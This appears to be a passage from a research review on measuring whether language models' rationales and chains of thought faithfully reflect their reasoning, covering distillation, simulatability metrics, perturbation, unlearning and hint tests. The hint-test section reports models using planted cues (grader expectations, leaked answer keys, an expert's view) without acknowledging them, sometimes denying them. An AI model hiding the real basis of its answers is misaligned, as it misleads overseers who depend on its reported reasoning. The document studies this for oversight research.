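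The comparison has another weakness. For the students, Hu and colleagues counted only the reasoning before the final response, but for the earlier models they counted the whole response. This difference may account for some of the drop from 0.53 to 0.34.

### Where the habit of long reasoning is stored

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues looked for the effects of long traces in the students' weights. Their students learned through small adapters, which changed each layer's weights along 16 directions. Kim and colleagues varied how much the teacher reasoned and found that students of long-reasoning teachers shared between five and eight of these directions. Most of this overlap disappeared when the teacher stopped writing long, reflective solutions.

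They then removed the shared part from students trained on the longest solutions. These are averages over nine combinations of teacher and student on 200 competition math problems:

| Student | Words such as "wait" per 1,000 words | Tokens per solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| The same, with the shared part removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
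| The same, with solutions cut off at a similar length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |

Removing the shared part got rid of the reflective style and restored most of the lost accuracy. Cutting the solutions short did much less, so length alone was not the problem.

Kim and colleagues also added the shared part, at twice its normal strength, to students that had learned short solutions. The students' output began to include "wait" and self-questioning, but most of the students could no longer finish a solution. For two of the three teacher families, the share of completed solutions fell from over 80% to 0.1%.

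It is less certain that the shared part is specifically about reflection. In one teacher family, removing random directions from the adapter's own changes suppressed the reflective words almost as well. Reflection and length also usually declined together. The exception was one family, where the teacher's solutions first halved in length while it still wrote its reasoning in a separate section. The students kept about 55% of the shared part through that change. When the teacher then stopped reasoning separately and its solutions shortened by a similar proportion, the students kept only 17%.

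Hu et al. and Kim et al. both found that student models easily pick up the appearance of long reasoning. Accuracy rose in Hu et al. but fell in Kim et al., perhaps because Kim et al. used smaller students and trained them on far fewer problems.

### Attending to the same sentences

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that students do become more like their teacher in one respect. They wanted to stop competitors from training models on a company's reasoning traces, so they looked for the sentences that affect a student most.

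When a model processes a token, its attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens. Some heads repeatedly focus on a handful of sentences much earlier in the text. Hartman and colleagues used these heads to score every sentence in 128 traces, once for the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, and once for a 3-billion-parameter student. They then compared the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order:

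| Traces from | Student before distillation | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Distillation modestly increased the overlap between the sentences important for the student and those important for the teacher. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences, but most of the overlap existed before distillation, perhaps because some sentences are important for any language model.

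This doesn't contradict the results on human effort, because Hartman and colleagues had both models read the teacher's text, whereas Hu and colleagues measured how much each model wrote on its own. A student could recognize an important step in someone else's solution and still misjudge when its own solution needs one.

To test whether the sentences matter for learning, Hartman and colleagues deleted some of them from the teacher's traces, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. The 3-billion-parameter student learned less from the MATH traces as a result, and deleting random sentences did less harm. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU, the deletions had no such effect. This fits the results of Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students also did well on multiple-choice questions despite damaged rationales. However, Hartman and colleagues chose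 which sentences to delete by type first and attention score second, so it is unclear whether attention identified the useful ones.

### A search that the student could not copy

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) directly checked whether a student's steps make sense, which counting reflective words or measuring attention does not show. The teacher was a set of Python programs that solved nine kinds of puzzle. Patel turned the programs' steps into rationales and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on them.

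The model learned to answer at least 99% of new puzzles of four kinds, including unit conversions and Roman numerals. The procedures for solving these go straight from the question to the answer. The model failed on code-breaking puzzles in which symbols stand for digits and operators. Solving one requires a search, in which the program guesses what a symbol means, checks the guess against every equation and goes back if it fails. The program solved 71% of these puzzles, but the model never solved more than 7%, despite eleven versions of the rationales and further training with rewards.

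The model's arithmetic was nearly perfect, but it often drew the wrong conclusions from it. In one solution, it was looking for a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and dropped the right option. On the most common type of line that eliminates an option, the arithmetic was always correct, but the conclusion followed from it only 35% of the time.

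Patel attributes this to the training text, where the phrase "none matches" was true every time it appeared, so the model could learn to write it at that point in a line without learning to check it. This agrees with the findings on effort and reflective style, where the student also copied the form of the reasoning without what made it work. Patel's evidence is more direct because one can check each conclusion against the numbers beside it.

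When Patel put the complete key to the symbols in the prompt and retrained the model, its score rose from 3% to 57%. Half the key raised it to only 5%. Patel takes this as proof that the model failed because it had to search. But the full key also removes most of the difficulty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of searching from that of other things that make the puzzles hard. It also used only 42 puzzles.

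The title is also broader than the evidence. The puzzles came from a public competition, and the winners did get a model to solve many of them by having it memorize a catalog of 4,205 symbol patterns with the possible solutions for each, so it only had to search a short list.

Patel had some success with another kind of puzzle, which asks for the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. With rationales that Patel designed by hand, the model scored about 5%. Those rationales gave the correct rule without showing how to find it, which is easy to do when the writer already knows the answer. Patel then used STaR's approach and trained the model on its own successful attempts, which contained searches it could carry out. This raised its score from 53% to 68%. The model still solved only half of the puzzles whose rule combined three shifted or rotated copies of the input, where the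 search is longest.

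## Judging a rationale by what it lets a reader predict

Patel could mark each line of a puzzle solution right or wrong, but most rationales contain no arithmetic to check. A more widely applicable test is whether a rationale helps a simulator, which may be a person or a second model, predict the original model's answer. A rationale improves simulatability if the simulator predicts the answer better with it than without it.

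The simulator has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion". From the question alone, a simulator would probably guess "have fun", but after reading "Greasy food upsets the stomach" it could switch to "indigestion". Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) favored this test in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* because most researchers were scoring machine-written rationales by how closely their wording matched human ones. By that standard, a rationale for "have fun" would score higher than the one about greasy food, even though the model answered "indigestion".

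### When the rationale gives the answer away

The simplest score is the raw difference in the simulator's accuracy:

raw difference = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

The rationale "The answer is indigestion" would do very well on this score without explaining anything. This is the problem of leakage.

To limit its effect, Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. They trained a T5 model as the simulator, randomly hiding the question or the rationale during training so that it learned to use both. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can get the model's answer from the rationale alone. LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking items equal weight, however many there are of each:

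LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose rationales raise the simulator's accuracy by 25 points on leaking items and lower it by 5 points on the rest. LAS is then (25 − 5)/2, or 10. If 80% of the items leak, the raw difference is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5, or 19. If 97% leak, it rises to about 24, while LAS stays at 10.

A rationale can lower accuracy by misleading the simulator. One question in CoS-E asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human-written rationale is only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options.

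Leakage in this sense isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who read "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" could pick "have fun" from the options without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

They compared human rationales with those of T5 models that combined answering and explaining in different ways:

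| Source of rationales | CommonsenseQA, simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | e-SNLI, simulator accuracy | e-SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| Model writes a rationale for every option, then chooses | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |
| Model writes one rationale, then answers | 82.2 | 3.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| Model answers, then explains its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
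| Model learns answering and explaining as separate tasks | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model that answered before writing its rationale had the highest simulator accuracy, above that of the human rationales, but its LAS was slightly negative. The separate-tasks model had the lowest LAS, and its rationales tended to mislead the simulator when they did not leak the answer. This model resembles the setup that Hsieh and colleagues used to improve accuracy, in which nothing requires the rationale to support the answer.

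LAS still rewards leaking rationales, although it limits their share of the score to half. When 97% of items leak, the remaining 3% determine the other half, which makes the result noisy. The 6.7 in the table has a margin of error of 4.5 points. If every item leaks, LAS is undefined.

The score also depends on the simulator. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5, the score for human rationales on e-SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Three of the researchers acted as simulators on 600 items, and their item-by-item gains correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

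Asking people to rate the rationales would not solve the problem. In 902 ratings by crowd workers, LAS did not predict which rationales people liked. The best predictor was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the rationale alone.

### What this means for SCOTT

In SCOTT, Wang and colleagues use a simulator to score how faithful their students' rationales are. They label the scores LAS, but the formula they give is the raw difference, which doesn't separate leaking from non-leaking items. If they used that formula, higher scores may partly reflect more leakage rather than better reasons. Contrastive decoding favors words that the right answer makes more likely, and the most obvious such word is the answer itself.

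Other evidence suggests that it was not all leakage, since their annotators also found that contrastive decoding produced more rationales that supported the answer. The better evidence that students became more faithful is the test in which they replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more accuracy than those trained on greedy ones, and this result does not depend on the simulator. But a student that merely copied an answer stated in its rationale would also lose accuracy when that answer was replaced.

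The raw difference also makes their finding that larger students are more accurate but less faithful harder to interpret. If a larger student gets more questions right, a simulator may be able to predict its answers from the questions alone. The rationale could then improve those predictions less, lowering the score even if the larger student relied on its rationales as much as a smaller one.

### Counting only new information

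REV, the measure of informativeness by Chen and colleagues, deals with leakage by giving the answer away in the baseline, the vacuous statement that merely joins question and answer. One T5 model learns to predict the answer from this statement alone, and another learns to predict it from the statement and a rationale. The score compares their probabilities:

REV = log p(answer | rationale, vacuous statement) − log p(answer | vacuous statement)

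Suppose the first model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.5 for the hamburger question. If a good rationale raises this to 0.8, REV is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. A rationale that only repeats the vacuous statement leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores 0. One that points to another answer and lowers the probability to 0.4 scores −0.22.

On ECQA, vacuous statements scored high under both LAS and the raw difference but low under REV. REV also helps explain why chain-of-thought prompting did little for commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of them correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, but the average REV of their rationales was similar, at 0.92 and 0.99. Both models gave informative support for their answers whether or not they were right.

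The human rationales in QuaRTz scored 1.39 on average and those in ECQA 0.79, compared with 0.24 for CoS-E and 0.08 for e-SNLI. Chan and colleagues blamed KNIFE's poor results on ECQA and QuaRTz on the quality of the rationales, but these scores don't support that explanation. The scores can't be compared cleanly across datasets, however, because they also depend on how well the model predicts each dataset's answers from vacuous statements.

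Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out a flaw in REV's baseline. The vacuous statement contains the answer, so a model that learns to copy the answer from it gains nothing from any rationale. REV also withholds the original question from both models, so a "rationale" that merely restated the question scored 0.436, the highest REV score in their paper.

RORA instead tries to make the evaluating model ignore the words that leak. It has three steps:

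1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Jiang and colleagues use integrated gradients to find the words it relies on most. A model this small can hardly learn to reason, so these words are probably giveaways.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer in turn, leaving the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged. The correct answer stays the same, so the giveaway words now point to the wrong answer in some versions.
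3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty if it does not predict equally well from each.

Simply deleting the giveaway words would leave clues behind. In English, for example, a gap before a verb may show that the missing word was a negation. The loss in the third step is

loss = Σ over versions [prediction loss + λ × slope²]

The slope measures how fast the prediction loss on a version would change if one scaled the model's outputs up or down. A model that still relied on giveaway words would be overconfident where they pointed to the wrong answer. Scaling its outputs down would reduce the loss there, so the model would incur a large penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

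RORA then compares the resulting model with one that receives only the question:

RORA = log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question)

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the supplied facts include "People can ride horses." They scored such facts alone, the facts followed by "The answer is True", a vacuous statement, and the bare answer:

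| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Vacuous statement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Raw difference | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores the facts about the same whether or not the answer is included, and ranks both versions above the texts that explain nothing. Its scores also correlated better with people's ratings of individual rationales (0.36, against 0.05 for REV). The raw difference can still be useful, since both it and RORA ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as people did.

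RORA's scores depend on its settings. When Jiang and colleagues raised λ above 100, the evaluating model began to ignore useful words too, and all the scores fell toward zero. Neither RORA nor REV checks whether a rationale is true. Their evaluating models learn from correct answers, not from the answers of the model that wrote the rationale, so the two metrics can show that a text contains a good reason for an answer but not that a particular model would use it.

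### Predicting answers to other questions

One way around leakage is to have the simulator predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. (This Chen is not the Chen behind REV.)

In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it is not. The explanation is plausible and its background facts are correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

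To measure this, the researchers have language models write follow-up questions based on each explanation. Human annotators decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They may fill gaps with common sense, so "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. Questions that the explanation doesn't settle drop out, which left about 59% of those for StrategyQA. The remaining questions give two scores:

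precision = share of these questions where the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

If an explanation implies answers to five questions and the model gives four of those answers, the explanation's precision is 80%. An explanation is more general if it applies to a wider range of cases, so "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". An explanation can be general without being precise, and in these experiments the two scores were almost unrelated.

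The table shows average precision on StrategyQA and on a task in which the model predicts which of two replies to an online post people preferred:

| Model | StrategyQA, reasoning first | StrategyQA, explanation after | Preferences, reasoning first | Preferences, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so around 80% is not impressive. Explanations written after the answer were about as precise as chains of thought. (According to the paper's text, chains of thought were slightly more precise on StrategyQA and slightly less precise on the preference task, but its table shows the opposite.) GPT-4 also acted as the simulator for the preference task, because it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. This may raise the scores of GPT-4's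 own explanations, since it was predicting its own answers.

Precision has no baseline showing how well readers could predict a model's answers without an explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader with good general knowledge could predict many of their answers anyway. But the explanations do affect the score, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected.

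People also rated how plausible the explanations were (factually correct and logically coherent). The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, although the raters' correlation with one another was 0.388. More plausible explanations did not help people predict the model better. Training models to write explanations people approve of might therefore not make the models more predictable, which is a reason to train on counterfactual simulation directly.

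### Measuring an explanation by teaching with it

In the tests so far, the simulator reads an explanation and then makes a prediction. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, describe a different method, by Pruthi and colleagues, in which a student model learns from explanations and then has to manage without them. The student learns to reproduce a teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. It usually has fewer training examples than the teacher had, or is a simpler model, so that there is room for explanations to help. Training with explanations adds a term to the loss:

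loss = mismatch with teacher's answers + β × mismatch with teacher's explanations

The number β sets the weight of the explanations. Both students then receive new inputs without explanations, and the score is

teaching score = agreement with explanations in training − agreement without them

where agreement is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. A rationale that merely states the answer should add little here, because the student already trains on the teacher's answers and sees no rationale in the test.

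Explanations may have little room to improve a student model's agreement with its teacher. Fernandes and colleagues trained students to imitate a classifier of film reviews. Without explanations, the students agreed with the classifier on 81.7% of new reviews after 500 training examples and 84.8% after 2,000. Explanations that raised agreement by three points would therefore help a student trained on 500 examples about as much as 1,500 more examples. The explanations in this study mark influential parts of the input, but the same test can use free-text rationales.

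In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared this method with the use of a language model as judge. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. This supplies the baseline that precision lacks. The table gives the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

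| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A program identified the sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the model's answer. A fixed template then turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Having a language model rewrite these results more fluently produced a gain of at most 2.4 points.

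Hong and Roth found that chains of thought did far better than explanations written after the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues counted only questions that the explanation settled, while Hong and Roth picked the second question at random from the same passage, so a short explanation of the first answer would often have no bearing on it.

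Much of the gain from chains of thought also seems to come from information about the passage rather than the model. Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 with those models' own chains. In one of their examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought practically answers it by stating that the passage doesn't mention that office. Leakage can therefore return even when the question changes.

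For the teaching test, Hong and Roth trained one small student on a model's answers and another on its answers and explanations. They checked whether the gains from teaching and the gains with the judge followed a similar order across models and scoring methods. Agreement was strongest for chains of thought, which were also the only type of explanation that consistently improved the student. Agreement was weak or negative for the templates built from influential sentences and words.

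Hong and Roth's explanation is that the two tests measure different things. A judge can immediately use a sentence from the passage to answer another question about that passage, while a student has to learn something from that sentence that still helps when the explanation is gone. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence because three models and two scoring methods would give only six data points for each type of explanation, and the two methods usually give similar results.

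### Why prediction does not establish cause

Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness because they hold that a faithful explanation lets a human or machine predict the model's outputs. This standard is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires an explanation to accurately reflect the model's reasoning, since a rationale can help a reader predict an answer very well even if it played no part in producing that answer.

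Rationales written after the answer cannot have caused it, yet in Hase and colleagues' experiment on e-SNLI they let the simulator predict nearly every answer and matched human rationales on LAS. Such a rationale can score well because the answer shaped it, or because something else shaped both. For example, GPT-4 might encode the fact that pork is uncommon in Morocco, and that fact could produce its answer about the BLT and, separately, its explanation. The explanation would then help a reader predict GPT-4's other answers about pork, even if deleting the explanation would have changed none of them.

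Suppose the hypothetical model that always picks the first option has learned to write a sensible argument for whichever option that is. For the hamburger question, it writes that friends often meet over food to enjoy themselves. A simulator would correctly predict "have fun", and RORA would find new information in the rationale. Follow-up questions could reveal that the model always picks the first option, but only if they changed the order of the options. Questions based on its explanation would more likely change the food or the people eating it.

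A high teaching score is also inconclusive. Wadhwa and colleagues showed with shuffled rationales that an explanation can be good for teaching just because it contains useful words, whether or not the teacher reasoned as it describes.

A low score also doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores may generate the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks and still answer that pigs cannot. Its answer would be consistent with its explanation, but people who know that pigs are omnivores would predict the opposite answer. To find out whether a rationale caused an answer, researchers have to change the rationale or the input and see whether the answer changes.

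## Testing a rationale by changing the input or the rationale

If a model's answer and its rationale come from the same reasoning, damaging the question should affect both. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on T5 models that answer first and then explain. They added random noise to the vectors representing the question and increased it until the answers broke down. A model fails this test if the noise degrades only one of the two outputs, for example if the model still writes a good rationale for "have fun" after it has stopped giving that answer.

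On the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun", with a sensible rationale, up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, its answer was no longer one of the options, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the rationales were least useful at 20.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also checked whether the answer and the rationale depend on the same parts of the question. For each input token i, with vector x_i, they calculated

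importance for the answer = Σ over answer tokens k of ‖∂(score of k)/∂x_i‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The same sum over the rationale's tokens gives the importance for the rationale. They then masked the 10, 20 or 30% of tokens that mattered most for the answer and retrained the model on the masked questions. Its rationales got worse than when they masked random tokens. Masking the tokens that mattered most for the rationale likewise hurt the answers.

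They call both tests necessary but not sufficient, and a model could pass them quite easily. Enough noise stops a model from writing sensible English, so the answer and rationale would both fail even if they were unrelated. Words such as "hamburger" and "friends" matter to almost anything a model could write about that question. Because these models write the answer first, a garbled answer can also garble the rationale.

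### Cutting a chain short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain off after every sentence, starting with an empty chain, and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer from the first half of a chain as from the whole chain, the second half made no difference to the answer.

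In a second experiment, another model put a mistake into one sentence and the chatbot continued from there. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the whole population owns at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%, the right option. With 20% in place of 24%, the chatbot calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues say that it often picks the closest option in such cases, and they cite this example, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

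Their score for each test is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the cut or mistake could fall. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed an answer. The last two columns give accuracy in percent:

| Test | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
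| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied most on its chain of thought in the two tests where it did worst without one. However, on LogiQA the chain hardly improved accuracy even though it often changed the answer, and on HellaSwag it lowered the model's accuracy.

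Adding mistakes to the chain changed more answers than cutting it did on every test. A mistake can lead a model to a wrong answer it would not have given on its own, so a changed answer shows that the model used the chain it received, but not that it needed one.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a chain helps for reasons other than its stated content. Replacing the chain with a row of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not help. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so its choice of words probably did not encode useful hidden information.

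Larger models seemed to depend less on their chains. On seven of eight tests, writing a chain changed the answer more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter one. When models solved addition problems, the chain mattered less if the model was larger or there were fewer numbers to add. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger, more capable models often write less faithful reasoning.

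But this experiment only measured whether the answer with a chain differed from the answer without one. A model that can add 264 and 964 without writing anything will get 1,228 with or without a chain. Its written steps could still describe how it adds, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 did not. The size result also came from one model family. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether it holds in others, and its title suggests the main worry, that a model may score as unfaithful because it is good at the task.

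### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights. Suppose a model writes that fog forms when water vapor condenses, and then answers "marsh". If we delete that sentence, the model may still use the fact to answer "marsh". Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the weights.

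They take one sentence of a chain at a time and train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, changing only a part of the network that seems to store facts. The copy then answers the question directly, without a chain, so no written reasoning can influence it. A chain counts as faithful if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer. For single steps there is a finer score:

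score of a step = p(original answer | original model) − p(original answer | model with the step erased)

On average, the copies kept around 95% or more of their answers to other questions from the same test, and their MMLU scores barely changed. This suggests that the erasure did not produce the result simply by breaking the model.

Tutek and colleagues compared their method with inserting mistakes, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging their published results over the models gives these shares of chains whose answer changed:

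| Test | Erasing a step | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 45.8% | 26.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 54.8% | 34.5% |
| Sports (is a sentence about sports plausible?) | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| StrategyQA | 43.0% | 40.1% |

Erasing changed more answers than mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The only large exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where erasing changed 22.2% of answers and mistakes changed 49.7%.

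Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. If an answer survives erasure, the chain may be unfaithful, but the erasure may also have missed its target, or the model may have had a second line of reasoning to the same answer. They are more confident about answers that change. That confidence is less justified when the erased step states the answer, as the last step of a chain often does. In one of their examples, erasing such a step lowered the probability of the answer, "marsh". Training a model to make "marsh" less likely could change its answer whatever its reasons were, and the yes/no score counts that step like any other.

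The method also doesn't work for questions where writing a chain changes the model's answer, although Lanham and colleagues consider such a change the clearest sign that a model relies on its reasoning.

People are poor at identifying which reasoning steps matter to a model's answer. Tutek and colleagues had participants rate how well individual steps supported the answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the erasure scores.

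### Hints in the prompt

Researchers can also add something to the prompt to influence the answer, usually a hint toward a wrong one, and check whether the rationale mentions it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete rationale should include it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used cues such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons. The hypothetical model that always picks the first option would behave the same way.

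In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' unfaithful chains of thought were longer than their faithful ones, so length isn't a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in some cases reasoning models even denied that the question contained a hint while using it. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

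In March 2026 Young ran a larger version with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all favoring the same wrong answer. One hint, which only moved that answer to the top of the list, changed few answers. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

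Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each of these chains depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a professor's belief, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three other models judged the chains without a match. The last two columns give the share of switches that each method counted as acknowledged:

| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
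|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking tags contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

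Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, and most open about breaking rules. Claude Sonnet 4's judgments support this, but under the second method, models are most open about the professor's opinion. A chain can mention a hint without relying on it. For example, it might note the professor's view and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A phrase search would count that as acknowledging the hint, but a judge looking for dependence might not.

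As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and their size explained little of the difference. The models' ranking changes between the two methods, although Young says it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first under the second method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young's suggested explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The kind of hint can make an even larger difference. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on a set of logic puzzles and found that it mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An admission rate is therefore hard to interpret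 without knowing which hints and judge were used.

How often the hint is mentioned also depends on whether one reads the reasoning chain or the final response. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short final response that leaves out most of the reasoning would produce the same gap.

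### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hint tests only detect the influences that a researcher thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general standard, by which whatever in the question affects the answer should do so through the rationale. With I for the input, R for the rationale and O for the answer, they set three requirements:

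sufficiency: H(O | R) is low

completeness: MI(I; O | R) ≈ 0

necessity: changing R changes O

H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the rationale. MI is mutual information, the amount by which the question would reduce that remaining uncertainty:

MI(I; O | R) = H(O | R) − H(O | I, R)

A rationale can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, when the model that always picks the first option writes a rationale about friends meeting over food, the rationale supports the answer "have fun" but doesn't affect which answer the model picks.

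A rationale can also be necessary without being complete. Suppose a model writes that nobody eats to get indigestion, and then picks the first of the two remaining options. Editing the rationale to rule out "have fun" instead would change the answer. But the order of the options also affects the answer, and the rationale doesn't mention it.

A rationale can be complete without being sufficient. Suppose a model writes "Hamburgers usually contain beef" and then chooses an answer at random. The rationale doesn't determine the answer, but it omits nothing relevant, because the question doesn't help predict the answer either.

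Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is slightly too strong. By the formula above, MI(I; O | R) can't be larger than H(O | R), so a rationale that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. A chain of thought could therefore count as complete without mentioning a hint in the prompt, if it supports the hinted answer so strongly that the prompt adds nothing to a reader's prediction.

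To measure sufficiency, they give the rationale to an outside model and calculate the entropy of that model's answer. For the other two properties, they block the connections through which the answer draws on either the question or the rationale, and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

shortcut score = KL[p(O | I, R), p(O | R)]

necessity score = KL[p(O | I, R), p(O | I)]

KL is the divergence used in on-policy distillation. A faithful chain should have a low shortcut score and a high necessity score. A second pair of scores uses gradients. If g_t is the strength with which a tiny change to token t's vector would affect the loss on the answer, then

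share of the question = Σ over question tokens of g_t / Σ over all tokens of g_t

and the rationale's share has the same form. A large share for the question suggests a shortcut, and a large share for the rationale suggests that the answer depends on it.

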